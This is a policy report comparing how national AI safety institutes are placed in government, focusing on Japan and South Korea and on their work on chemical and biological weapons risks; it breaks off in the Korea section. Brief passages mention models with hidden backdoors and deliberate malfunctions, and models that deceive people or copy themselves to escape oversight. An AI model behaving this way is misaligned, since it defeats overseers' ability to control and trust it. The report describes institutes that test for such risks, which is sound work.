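# Where national AI safety institutes sit in government, and whether it affects their work on weapons risks

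## AI safety institutes, their host ministries and weapons risks

An AI safety institute is a public body that studies and tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and failures. The UK and the US announced the first two in November 2023. A year later, nine countries and the EU had an institute or an office that served as one. The institutes mostly run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. They also write guidance for other testers and advise ministers. Among other dangers, they check whether a model could help someone make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

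Governments have put their AI safety institutes in very different places. Japan's belongs to an agency under the industry ministry, Singapore's to a university research centre, and in France the secretariat for defence and national security helps steer the work. An institute's location could matter a lot for work on weapons, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret and most of the people who negotiate about such weapons work in foreign ministries. It could also matter very little, if money and access to AI companies determine what an institute does.

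### From Bletchley to Seoul

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the institute model to the UK. In April 2023 the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to study the most advanced AI models, with £100 million in initial funding. It renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in November, when it hosted the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. In the Bletchley Declaration, the governments at the summit named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern.

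The US launched its institute at the same summit, and Japan set one up in February 2024. The EU's AI Office and Singapore's institute followed in the first half of that year. Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre. In May 2024, at the second summit in Seoul, South Korea announced plans for an institute, and a group of governments signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The Washington think tank CSIS described the new bodies in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) as publicly funded research institutions that give governments the in-house expertise to examine cutting-edge models for risks to public and national security.

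Most AI safety institutes are not regulators. A regulator can demand documents, forbid a sale or impose a fine. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the UK institute has no legal power even to make a company share a model and depends on the goodwill of the leading laboratories.

Araujo and colleagues suggest that companies cooperate with the institutes because they fear tougher rules if they refuse. CSIS offered a friendlier explanation, comparing the institutes with the US road safety agency, which crash-tests cars and awards them up to five stars. Most carmakers take part willingly because a good rating sells cars. The analogy slightly overstates the institutes' power, since the road safety agency can also order recalls.

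The EU AI Office is the exception because it enforces the AI Act, the law that regulates AI across the European market, and has also taken on the tasks of a safety institute. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, called it an outlier for this reason in *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, and asked whether a new scientific body might do the testing better.

### The first wave as it looked in 2024

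Araujo and colleagues' comparison from October 2024 is out of date, but it is still the clearest account of what the early institutes had in common. They grouped the UK, US and Japanese institutes as a "first wave". All three were technical bodies inside government with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI, rather than AI policy in general, and none had regulatory powers. They thought the lack of powers was partly an advantage, since it kept the institutes small, quick and out of some political fights.

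They also found that the institutes shared three functions. The institutes did research, most of it practical and experimental, worked on standards (guidelines and procedures that companies and other testers could adopt), and connected governments, industry and outside researchers. Evaluations were part of all three functions, because a good test is a piece of research, can be used to develop a standard, and can be shared between governments.

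By 2024 only the UK institute had published substantial work on actual evaluations, including tests of whether models could provide expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology that could be used to cause harm. The US institute had detailed plans. Japan's had announced that it would do no research and development of its own, so Araujo and colleagues expected it to reuse other institutes' tests. They guessed that the EU and Canada would end up in a similar position, given their staff, money and access to the big AI companies. They made this forecast before Canada had published any news about its institute.

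All three first-wave institutes sat under civilian ministries: science and technology in the UK, commerce in the US and industry in Japan. Their work on chemistry and biology still differed widely, so civilian versus military control can't explain the difference. Funding is an obvious possible explanation. The UK institute had around £100 million, while the US one had $10 million for 2024/25 and Japan's budget was unclear. Three cases are too few to settle the matter, but they are a reason to consider resources when comparing ministries.

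### The International Network

The institutes have had a common forum since November 2024, when its members first met in San Francisco. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, had launched the idea at the Seoul summit. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement and looked like possible members, but according to CSIS the US government confirmed Kenya for the last place instead.

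The group first called itself the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In its founding *Mission Statement* (2024), the members, who describe themselves as "technical organisations", set four priorities: research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, common practices for testing, shared ways of interpreting results, and the inclusion of countries at every level of development. The statement does not mention weapons or the diplomats who deal with them.

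In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members of the international network of AI safety institutes dropped "safety" from its name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK took over as Network Coordinator. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government press release that announced the change, says it was meant to help the science of measurement keep pace with the technology.

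The Network's work since then fits its new name. In February 2026 the members set out points of agreement and disagreement in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. In July, around a meeting in Seoul, they finished their first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which is written for practitioners. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers how to choose a benchmark, keep results comparable and elicit a model's full ability, and which logs to keep. All of this would apply equally well to testing weapons knowledge or a customer service chatbot. In a companion essay that does mention CBRN, the Canadian institute argues for openness about test methods but would withhold sensitive details such as CBRN datasets.

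### Why weapons come into it

Lack of expertise has always been one of the obstacles to making biological and chemical weapons, and AI models are good at supplying expertise. The fullest shared assessment of this risk is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote with advice from nominees of over 30 countries and intergovernmental organisations. In its chapter on biological and chemical risks, the report finds that general-purpose AI systems can provide detailed information relevant to developing such weapons and can help people past technical difficulties. In one study, an OpenAI model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. In 2025, several leading developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop such weapons.

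It is much less clear how far this raises the real danger. Some experts think that equipment, controlled materials and practical difficulty still stop most novices. The best evidence would come from "uplift" studies, which compare how well people do a task with an AI model and with, say, only the internet. Earlier uplift studies found little or no effect, but a more recent one found that AI helped substantially on tasks used as stand-ins for real weapons work. The samples were often small, and the results date quickly as models improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers evidence only up to December 2025. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, from November 2026, cites a more recent warning from an international group of experts that better AI performance in tasks such as pathogen design is lowering the expertise that biological misuse requires.

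Researchers who run a realistic study of AI and weapons, or publish the results, may unintentionally break national security law or a weapons treaty, so they often use harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Much of the relevant data is also classified. An institute under a security agency might therefore find this work easier than a university centre would, and Araujo and colleagues thought that the early institutes may have benefited from sensitive information held elsewhere in government. But a civilian institute could get much the same benefit by working with a security agency that has the data.

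States negotiate on these weapons elsewhere, under treaties such as the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions. A state's disarmament delegation, the officials and advisers who represent it at a treaty's meetings, usually works under the foreign ministry, with help from defence officials and scientists.

### Placement, and a way to compare

An institute's placement in government has three parts. The host body employs the staff and holds the budget. The steering body, which may be a ministry, a secretariat or a council, sets or approves the priorities. The responsible minister is politically accountable for the institute.

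Araujo and colleagues list the host of Japan's AI safety institute as the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which comes under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. But the government established the institute under its Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, a cabinet-level body. The institute could therefore be classed under industry policy or science, depending on whether one looks at its payroll or its founding.

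Germany's National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create an AI security institute, and four cities are competing to host it. Wählisch (2026) argues in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that the choice of city matters far less than what the government asks the institute to do, how it fits in with other agencies, and what happens if its staff find something dangerous. What happens then depends on which officials the researchers can call and whether those officials have to act, which is largely a question of where the institute sits in government.

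Six existing arrangements cover most of the range. (It is safest to name each institute by its country or jurisdiction, since the Canadian and US bodies share the acronym CAISI.)

- Japan: an agency under the industry ministry hosts the institute.
- South Korea: the institute is part of a state research institute under the science ministry.
- Canada: the institute sits in the federal innovation department.
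- Singapore: a university centre does the work together with the country's digital regulator.
- France: the economy ministry and the secretariat for defence and national security steer the institute jointly.
- The EU: the AI Office is part of the European Commission.

Placement may predict how much each of these six institutes does about CBRN risks from AI, and whether it has ties to the disarmament delegations. If closeness to the security services is what matters, France should stand out for its work on CBRN risks. There is less basis for predicting ties to the delegations, because none of the six sits in a foreign ministry and any tie has to cross between parts of government.

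To answer the first question one needs some way of rating what the institutes do, here called weapons work. A scale from 0 to 3 is enough:

- 0: nothing public on CBRN risks.
- 1: the institute's mandate or agenda names them.
- 2: the institute holds expert exchanges or does research on methods.
- 3: the institute runs tests of models for CBRN risks, or commissions them.

The scale was made for this comparison, and no government or institute uses it. The UK institute would already have scored 3 in 2024 because of its chemistry and biology tests. The score reflects the most advanced kind of activity on public record, so a single commissioned test counts as much as a large standing programme. It also misses secret work. Testers sometimes withhold CBRN results altogether, so a 0 may mean either that an institute does no work on weapons risks or that it does not disclose that work.

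## Japan: an industry ministry agency overseen by a council of ministries

Japan's institute is a useful test of whether giving security officials a seat on an institute's council leads to work on weapons. An agency under the industry ministry employs the staff, but the foreign ministry, the defence ministry, the police and the National Security Secretariat have all had seats on the council since the month the institute opened. During its first two years, the institute mostly wrote guides for companies. By April 2026, a few months after the prime minister ordered a large expansion, its roadmap included chemical and biological weapons.

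### Host, council and committee

The staff of the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) work in its secretariat, which is inside IPA, a public agency for digital technology. According to the overview J-AISI (2026) published in July, IPA answers to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry and to the Digital Agency, which runs the government's digital services. Twelve ministries and agencies take part in the institute, along with five research or technical organisations. The five are IPA and four national research bodies, which cover industrial technology, communications, informatics and general science.

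The overview refers to IPA by two English names, "Innovation Platform Agency" and "IT Promotion Agency". IPA has announced on its website that it is changing its English name from Information-technology Promotion Agency to Innovation Platform Agency as part of a rebranding. Its Japanese name stays the same.

*新しい政策実装ニーズに応える公共機関の経営改革* (俣野, 2026), a presentation on IPA's management by its executive officer for planning, lists what the agency has taken on since 2024. The Digital Agency became its joint supervisor in April 2025. That August, IPA began to handle investments and debt guarantees for semiconductors and AI, so the agency that hosts Japan's AI safety institute also helps to finance the AI industry.

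Two bodies direct the secretariat. A council of the participating ministries and organisations, run by the Cabinet Office, considers government policy on AI safety and passes it on to the institute, which reports back on its plans and results. A steering committee discusses how to run the institute's projects. According to the Japanese version of the overview, J-AISI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026), the committee's ministry members are heads of divisions, a middle rank in the Japanese civil service. The institute's director, Akiko Murakami, chairs the committee, so it is more like a management board than an outside supervisor. Murakami is also an executive at the insurance group Sompo.

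That makes the Cabinet Office the main steering body, and it also provides some of the money. Its January 2026 slides, *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*, show that it transfers the latest funds to the industry ministry, which passes them to IPA. Political responsibility is also split. In December 2025, the prime minister ordered both the minister for AI strategy and the industry minister to expand the institute.

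The Cabinet Office wants to become a formal co-supervisor of the institute's work, which would require a change in the law. The July overview still lists only the industry ministry and the Digital Agency as IPA's supervisors.

### What a seat involves

All four security and foreign policy bodies have seats on both the council and the steering committee. The table lists the posts given in the council's founding terms (Cabinet Office, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート関係府省庁等連絡会議設置要綱*, 2024) and in the steering committee's draft terms (J-AISI, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート運営委員会等設置要綱（案）*, 2024).

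| Body | Seat on the council | Seat on the steering committee |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign ministry | Heads of the Foreign Policy Bureau and the Economic Affairs Bureau | A negotiator from a security policy division and an official from the international digital economy office |
| Defence ministry | Senior official for cybersecurity and information systems | Head of the cyber division |
| National Security Secretariat | A senior councillor | A councillor of lower rank |
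| National Police Agency | Head of the cyber bureau | Head of cyber planning |

The defence ministry and the police both chose cyber officials. That makes sense for an institute that deals with software, but these officials are unlikely to specialise in nerve agents or pathogens. No post in the table is dedicated to disarmament or to defence against CBRN weapons. The foreign ministry's seats are the closest to diplomacy, and one of its two bureaus on the council deals with economic affairs.

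The founding terms set no timetable for the council. It first met on 29 February 2024, for 35 minutes, with 22 people attending. The Cabinet Office's minutes, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）関係府省庁等連絡会議（第１回）議事要旨* (2024), include the opening speeches by Murakami and by Sanae Takaichi, then minister for science and technology policy and later prime minister. Takaichi asked the ministries to lend people as well as knowledge. The minutes record the ministries' replies in a single sentence, noting only that they spoke about how they would cooperate with the institute and contribute to it.

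The council held its second and third meetings online, for an hour each, in June 2024 and March 2025. The Cabinet Office also published minutes of both, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）関係府省庁等連絡会議（第２回）議事要旨* (2024) and *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）関係府省庁等連絡会議（第３回）議事要旨* (2025). By the third meeting, the health, agriculture and transport ministries had joined. The foreign ministry sent only an official from its Economic Affairs Bureau. The council then met informally between May and July 2025.

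In 2026 the ministries took up the institute's expansion in a larger forum, a meeting of division heads on AI strategy as a whole. The institute's slot on 22 January allowed 20 minutes for presentations and five for questions, according to Japan's Cabinet Office's *第2回人工知能戦略推進会議幹事会 議事要旨* (2026). This meeting included some officials from outside the cyber and economic fields, among them one from the foreign ministry's security policy division and one from the police agency's Security Bureau. At the next meeting, in April, the foreign ministry again sent an economic official and the defence ministry sent the head of an AI section in its cyber division, according to Japan's Cabinet Office's *第３回人工知能戦略推進会議幹事会 議事要旨* (2026). Officials asked questions at both meetings, but the minutes don't include what they asked.

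The steering committee should offer more influence, since under its draft terms it would meet about once a month. But the terms also include a smaller working group that would meet about once a week, with members from the Cabinet Office, the communications ministry, the industry ministry and the institute's own secretariat. None of the four bodies in the table belongs to that group by default, although the terms allow for extra members. If the working group makes most of the practical decisions, the security ministries would by default have no part in them.

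A seat on the council therefore gives a ministry regular briefings and a chance to object or offer help. The minutes don't show the security ministries giving the institute tasks or raising weapons, but they are too brief to show it if they had. When the Cabinet Office consulted on the institute's future in March 2026, it recorded a concern from someone it did not name that there was no forum for working out Japan's external position on international cooperation. This gap is strange, given that two foreign ministry bureaus sit on the institute's council.

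### Guides for companies

Most of the institute's published work helps businesses to use AI safely. J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes the main products, including two guides from 2024. One covers what an AI safety evaluation should include, and the other covers red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. In March 2025 the institute extended the evaluation guide to models that handle images and other media as well as text, and added detailed procedures to the red-teaming guide after trying them out on a prototype system. In September 2025 it released free software and test data so that companies could apply the guides.

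The institute released version 1.01 of a guidebook on data quality in December 2025 and a guidebook on responding to incidents caused by AI systems in January 2026. In March it published guides for companies that want to appoint a chief AI officer, with advice on the officer's role, training, procurement and audits. Working groups with more than 30 participating organisations study data quality, ways to certify AI systems, and AI safety in robotics and health care. Institute staff also help draft international and Japanese technical standards.

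The status report does not mention CBRN weapons. It defines AI safety in terms of fairness, privacy, security and transparency, and lists physical, psychological and economic harms to society. Its closest reference to weapons is a plan to build an evaluation environment that will lead to "the evaluation of frontier AI abuse", but it does not list the abuses. The report also describes four meetings with experts on AI security between February 2025 and January 2026, which dealt with cybersecurity and with weaknesses in AI systems and in the social systems that use them.

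In April 2026 the Cabinet Office set out a draft plan for strengthening the institute, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), in which it also assessed the institute's work so far. It found that the institute lacked the resources to build its own evaluation tools or carry out evaluations, so it relied on national research bodies and contractors. For example, the National Institute of Informatics had prepared a dataset for making the output of Japanese language models safer, and the safety institute then supplied it to other countries under its own name. Contractors including the electronics company NEC had built a tool that automatically checks whether a model gives harmful answers.

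According to the same assessment, the institute was not checking models for hidden backdoors, deliberate malfunctions or attempts to steer users' beliefs. The Cabinet Office attributed this gap in security work to a shortage of people and money, and concluded that as a result the institute had produced only guides for companies.

That explanation is probably right, though incomplete. A team of about 30 can't do what the UK institute does with more than 200, but its size does not explain why it spent its time on data quality and chief AI officers. An institute of the same size inside the defence ministry would probably have chosen differently, while corporate guidebooks are natural work for an agency that exists to promote digital industry. The security ministries' seats on the council did not change that focus.

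The number of participants may even have slowed the institute down. In the status report, J-AISI calls itself a "virtual organization" whose many member bodies have different rules for handling information and whose layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly and flexibly. Limits on civil service pay also make it hard to hire AI specialists.

### Staff and money

In its April plan, the Cabinet Office counted 31 staff at the institute, including people who also hold jobs at IPA or at RIKEN, the national research institute for general science. It put the institute's funding at ¥380 million from the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024. By its conversions, that is about a quarter of the US institute's 2024 budget and 2% of the UK institute's initial funding.

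The next supplementary budget set aside ¥8.8 billion to strengthen the institute, about 23 times as much. The money is for test facilities, computing power and the development of evaluation methods, mainly for the safety of what models write in Japanese. It also covers guidelines for AI agents and research by the national industrial technology institute on the safety of robots that work alongside people. Another item, more relevant to this report, is for studies of how to assess the safety and security of the most advanced models in advance. None of the spending items mentions weapons.

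In December 2025, Prime Minister Takaichi ordered the two responsible ministers to aim for a staff of 200, following the British model. Under the Cabinet Office's roadmap, the institute would grow to only 60 people in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028.

To speed up the growth, the Cabinet Office has been asking ministries to lend the institute 13 officials for one to two years. Three would work on AI security and national security, and five on guidelines and related work for fields such as health care, robotics, finance and education. Judging by these numbers, which were still under negotiation in April, helping industry will probably remain the larger part of the institute's work. By July the institute had also regrouped its six teams into three. One of the three is for evaluation and research, whereas none of the previous six had "evaluation" in its name.

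### New security tasks

Japan's first law specifically on AI, the AI Act, took full effect in September 2025. It set up the AI Strategic Headquarters, which coordinates policy across the government, and required a national plan for AI. The act did not make the institute a regulator. According to J-AISI's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), Japan still pursues AI safety mainly through guidelines and other soft law.

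Article 16 of the Act allows the government to study AI risks, and the Cabinet Office wants the institute to provide technical support. The examples in the Cabinet Office's April plan are deepfakes, infringements of intellectual property, and misinformation or bias that leads to unfair treatment in schools and hiring. These mostly concern individual rights, and none involves weapons.

The national plan has done more to change the institute's direction. The first version, from December 2025, called for roughly doubling the staff. The second, the Cabinet Office's *Japan’s Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), dates from July 2026 and gives the institute the new task of evaluating highly capable models "from the perspective of deterring events that threaten national security". The government also wants ministries to use the results when they revise their rules and operations. The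 Cabinet Office leads the work to build this capability, together with the communications and industry ministries.

The plan also gives the government's account of the institute's limited role in cyber defence. The institute is to collect information on how good AI models are at cybersecurity tasks and evaluate the models. Many other bodies, led by the Cabinet Secretariat, are responsible for protecting government systems and critical infrastructure.

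One item in the plan covers the response to cyberattacks, crime and terrorism, including "CBRNE terrorism" (the E is for explosives). The government gives the lead to the National Police Agency, alongside the Cabinet Secretariat and the communications ministry, and the item does not mention the institute. The police and the institute could still cooperate, since the police have a seat on the council, but different bodies are responsible for responding to a chemical or biological attack and for testing whether a model could help with one.

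The government divides diplomacy in a similar way. The Cabinet Office leads on cooperation through the International Network, and the foreign ministry is one of several ministries that share responsibility for it. The foreign ministry leads in international discussions on military uses of AI, with support from the defence ministry. The plan assigns the institute no part in those discussions.

### Weapons work: 1 out of 3

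The rating is based on the Cabinet Office's April plan, whose roadmap for the institute includes evaluations of "chemical and biological weapon making, deepfakes, copyright infringement" and similar problems. The list omits radiological and nuclear weapons, but it puts part of CBRN on the agenda of a named institute, which is enough for a 1.

Under the plan, the institute would first build an evaluation environment for such tests with IPA and its research partners. It would then use it to test whether people could misuse new models to cause serious harm, starting with language models and moving on to AI agents and robots. The first candidates are new products from companies that have signed a memorandum of cooperation with the institute. Anthropic signed one in October 2025, covering the exchange of information on evaluations and the development of tools and benchmarks. The published summary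 includes no promise of access to models before their release.

For national security work, the Cabinet Office intends to consult the defence ministry, the police and the National Cybersecurity Office. It also wants to use Japan's security clearance system to protect information, which would make it easier for a civilian institute to work with classified data. If these plans go ahead, the security ministries will have a practical role in the institute's work for the first time, more through sharing expertise and data than through their seats on the council.

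As of July 2026, Japan's institute gets a 1. A 0 would be too harsh given the roadmap, although that is a draft from the Cabinet Office, and the institute's own status report, published a week earlier, does not mention weapons. The institute falls short of a 2 because of that omission and because its expert meetings were about cybersecurity. A 3 is further off because the Cabinet Office judged in April 2026 that the institute could not yet carry out its own evaluations.

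## Korea: a state research institute under the science ministry

South Korea's institute is about as big as Japan's and also has a civilian host, but it took up weapons risks much earlier. In August 2025, nine months after it opened, its researchers met with US government laboratories in Livermore, California, to discuss how people might misuse AI models in CBRN fields. The US State Department supported the meeting and convened a second one in Korea five months later. The institute's account of the meetings does not mention Korea's foreign ministry.

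### From the ministry to the institute

The Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communications technology) oversees the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state laboratory. The Korea AI Safety Institute (Korea AISI) is an affiliate of ETRI, as 이 (2026) explains in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*. ETRI therefore hosts the institute, the ministry steers it, and the science minister answers for it. Japan's arrangement involves far more bodies.

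The institute opened on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul, more than a year before its legal basis took effect. That basis is Article 12 of the AI Basic Act, Korea's general law on AI, which came into force in January 2026. The institute's director, Kim Myuhng-joo, reproduced the article in the conference slides *보다 안전한 AI 생태계와 디지털 시민의식* (2025). It permits the science minister to operate an AI safety institute but does not oblige the minister to have one. It also lists six tasks:

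- defining and analysing risks to AI safety
- research on AI safety policy
- research on criteria and methods for evaluating AI safety
- research on safety technology and standards
- international exchange and cooperation
- support for making AI systems safe under Article 32 of the same law

The list does not mention weapons, but the article's definition of AI safety is broad enough to cover them, since it includes protecting people's lives, bodies and property from AI-related risks. The list includes no power to inspect a model or delay its release. Read strictly, the third task covers only research on how to evaluate models, although the institute also evaluates them.

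### Staff, money and computers

In *AI Security Strategy and South Korea's Challenges*, which CSIS published soon after the June 2025 presidential election, Sunha Bae and So Jeong Kim counted 14 staff at the institute. They doubted that so few people could study defence and security risks in depth on top of safety evaluation, policy research, technology development, standards and international cooperation. By January 2026 about 30 of the institute's researchers were available for one workshop, so the staff had at least doubled.

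The institute's funding also increased at about the same time. In October 2025, the director told the news service MLex that funding would rise sharply in 2026 (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*). The institute planned to spend the money on testing capacity and on partnerships with groups such as Scale AI, a US company that supplies data and tests for AI models. The institute's 2026 budget was 8.9 billion won.

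The group that actually tests models remained tiny. Lee Jeong-heon, a member of the National Assembly's science committee, obtained figures from the ministry and the institute in September 2026. The news site ZDNet Korea published them in 김 (2026), *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*. The evaluation office had seven people. One of them covered law and norms, which left six to test models. Lee's office compared this with three other countries:

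| Country | Staff in September 2026 | Planned staff | Budget in won |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 6 who test models | not given | 8.9 billion |
| US | 34 | 80 | about 23.2 billion |
| Japan | 31 | 60 in 2026, later 200 | more than 80 billion |
| UK | about 200, over 100 of them technical | not given | about 121.6 billion |

The staff figures make Korea's institute look smaller than it is, because Japan's 31 people are its entire institute, whereas Korea's six are only the testers. The two institutes had roughly the same total staff in early 2026. The budget gap is more informative, even though part of Japan's budget pays for research at other institutes. The UK has nearly 14 times Korea's budget, and the US has between two and three times as much as Korea.

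Korea's institute also has only five servers with the specialised chips that run AI models, and it rents two of them from a private cloud company. Lee's office thought this was too little to properly test the largest models, which have trillions of parameters. The shortage matters most for models that anyone can download, because a tester has to run those on its own machines. The UK institute, by comparison, has priority access to national computing resources worth £1.5 billion.

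Lee blamed some of this on the institute's place inside ETRI, arguing that an affiliate of a larger laboratory will struggle to recruit specialists and to evaluate models independently. Lee said the National Assembly should amend the AI Basic Act to give the institute its own budget and control over hiring. Korean politicians are already debating the institute's placement, but in terms of pay and autonomy. Nobody in the debate has proposed moving it closer to the defence ministry or the diplomats.

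Bae and Kim came closer to that, wanting Korea to consider a separate institution for national security threats. The existing institute would keep what they saw as its main job, the ethical and safety risks of AI in the private sector. That fairly described the institute's official role in mid-2025, but the institute soon went beyond it.

### How weapons enter the mandate

Korea AISI's *AI Safety Assessment* adds what Article 12 leaves out. It says one of the institute's jobs is to define the AI risks that need intensive management at the national level. The first example it gives is models that could support "the development, production, or acquisition of chemical or biological weapons". The second is models that could escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission.

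The institute presents both as examples from "global discussions". Korea therefore seems to have adopted an international priority rather than studied which weapons threaten Korea in particular. The example omits radiological and nuclear weapons, though the director's slides include all four CBRN categories in an overview of how people could misuse general-purpose AI.

The institute's policy team has a related task called "national security risk response". Korea AISI's *AI Safety Policy* explains that staff collect and analyse information about AI risks from a national security perspective, look for weaknesses that AI creates in national infrastructure, and develop countermeasures. This work could include weapons, but infrastructure is the only specific area mentioned. The same team advises companies on foreign regulations, studies the effects of AI on employment and the environment, and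 helps to draft and review agreements for international AI summits, which is the closest any of its listed tasks comes to diplomacy.

The AI Basic Act probably does not prevent the institute from testing commercial models for weapons risks. Article 4 exempts the use of AI for defence and national security, which CSIS regarded as a serious gap in Korea's security policy. But the exemption covers AI that the armed forces or the intelligence services use themselves. A commercial chatbot that could help someone produce a nerve agent is a civilian product, whatever the user intends.

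The institute, much like Japan's, works for a ministry that doesn't lead on AI security. In March 2025 the government set up a National AI Security Consultative Group, in which the presidential National Security Office is in charge and the National Intelligence Service coordinates the agencies. But Kim, the institute's director, said in the MLex interview that safety institutes around the world were turning away from hypothetical threats and towards malicious uses of AI.

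### The Livermore workshop

The State Department supported the first exchange, which took place from 25 to 28 August 2025. There the institute met with two US Department of Energy national laboratories, Pacific Northwest and Lawrence Livermore, which designs nuclear weapons. Researchers also came from the US institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. They presented analyses of recent threats and ways to reduce them.

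CBRN risks were the central theme of the Livermore workshop, according to Korea AISI's *[워크숍 소식] 미국 리버모어에서 열린 CBRN AI 안보 리스크 국제 협력 (8월말)* (2025). The participants discussed how people could exploit language models in biological or chemical threat scenarios and how to prevent it. Most of the programme covered methods for evaluating a model's safety, building benchmarks and organising red teaming, with practical exercises. Other sessions covered translation, which is a problem for Korean testers. A model's safeguards may not work equally well in every language, so an institute can't simply reuse results from tests in English.

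The two sides planned a second round in Korea for 10 to 13 November 2025. They eventually held it in January.

### Four days in Pangyo

The second exchange ran from 26 to 29 January 2026 at the institute's offices. This time the State Department convened it, under the title "CBRN AI Security Technical Exchange". About 30 people from the institute attended. The US sent 11 officials and researchers from the State Department, the same two laboratories and the US institute.

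Korea AISI's *[워크숍 업데이트] 인공지능안전연구소와 미국 전문가, CBRN 분야 AI 안보 관련 논의 개최* (2026) reports that the opening sessions covered how AI could contribute to the spread and misuse of weapons, especially biological ones. Specialists from the two laboratories then led sessions on the use of AI in chemical and biological research. They used case studies to discuss red teaming, benchmarks, and the problem that the same knowledge can serve both legitimate science and weapons. The participants wanted shared technical baselines so that institutes in different countries could compare their results.

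The Korean researchers presented their own tests of AI agents in sealed-off computer environments, software for large-scale benchmarking and red teaming, and research on automatically generating CBRN test questions. The CBRN research is significant because few institutes outside the UK and the US had publicly described any technical work specific to CBRN. Automation also suits an institute with only a handful of testers. Other sessions covered topics further from weapons, such as deepfake detection.

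The institute also took its foreign partners to ETRI and to the Agency for Defense Development, the state agency that develops weapons and other military technology for South Korea. The programme included expert discussions of CBRN red teaming and of AI research for defence. This was only a visit, and the institute has not announced a standing arrangement with the defence agency. In Japan at that time, by comparison, the defence ministry's part in the institute consisted mainly of seats for cyber officials on two committees.

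These expert meetings produced no published test results or joint method. The institute said it would keep working with the State Department and the laboratories. It is hard to tell how much the exchange depended on American initiative. The State Department backed both rounds, and the laboratories supplied much of the weapons expertise, which an electronics research institute does not have. If the US government lost interest, Korea would have to find that expertise domestically, perhaps at the Agency for Defense Development.

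### The missing foreign ministry

Neither of the institute's accounts mentions anyone from Korea's foreign ministry, which would normally lead the country's disarmament delegations. The account of the Pangyo meeting is fairly specific about who came, and it lists only the institute's own researchers on the Korean side. Officials may have helped arrange the meetings or attended without being mentioned, but on the public record, the State Department's partner in talks about AI and weapons was a research institute under the science ministry.

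Korea did have contacts with the US government on nuclear security and AI. In November 2024 the foreign ministry and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) hosted a meeting of their joint working group on nuclear security at Lawrence Livermore, the same laboratory that took part in the AI exchanges (NNSA, *Seventh Nuclear Security Working Group with United States and Republic of Korea*, 2024). The two countries' foreign ministries had also started a working group on AI that April, which deals with international standards, joint research and policy alignment (Werner, *South Korea and U.S. Establish Bilateral AI Working Group*, 2024).

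The foreign ministry therefore had one channel to Washington for nuclear security and another for AI, while the institute's talks on AI and CBRN apparently ran through a third. A technical exchange doesn't need diplomats, and researchers may speak more freely without them. But their absence becomes a problem later if the people who negotiate about these weapons never hear what the testers have learned.

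### A map of risks

The institute is also working on a more systematic way to sort out responsibilities, an AI Risk Map that breaks each risk into parts. According to the director's slides, half of the map covers causes and prevention. It records who or what causes the harm (an ordinary user, a malicious one, AI as a tool or AI acting by itself), at which stage from design to use this happens, and which weakness in policy, society, technology or industry allows it. The other half covers effects and the response, with a place for the ministry in charge, and its labels include defence.

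On the map, someone who used a publicly available model to plan a chemical attack would count as a malicious human at the stage of use. The entry for the responsible ministry would be the valuable part, because a finished map could show the institute's researchers whom to contact if they found something dangerous, though it would not oblige that ministry to act.

The institute has developed the map partly in discussion with the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank that brings together AI companies, policymakers and national security specialists. Their discussions began in July 2025 with the map's main components. In November a Korean delegation visited Washington, presented progress on the map and proposed joint work on mapping AI risks from a national security perspective. IST's *Putting Research into Policy Action* (2025), published that December, said the map would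 come out soon and the partners planned dedicated work on national security risks.

IST's article does not mention CBRN weapons. The institute itself made the connection in Pangyo, where it presented risk mapping to the American weapons specialists as a way to support national security. The map is a classification tool, so it can show that nobody is watching a certain danger, but someone then has to test the models.

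### Forty-two models, none before release

Between January 2025 and April 2026, the institute's small team evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models. In May 2026 it published a list naming the models and the kinds of test, but not the results. The only Korean model with a published evaluation was Kanana, from the internet company Kakao. The institute had tested it with the Telecommunications Technology Association.

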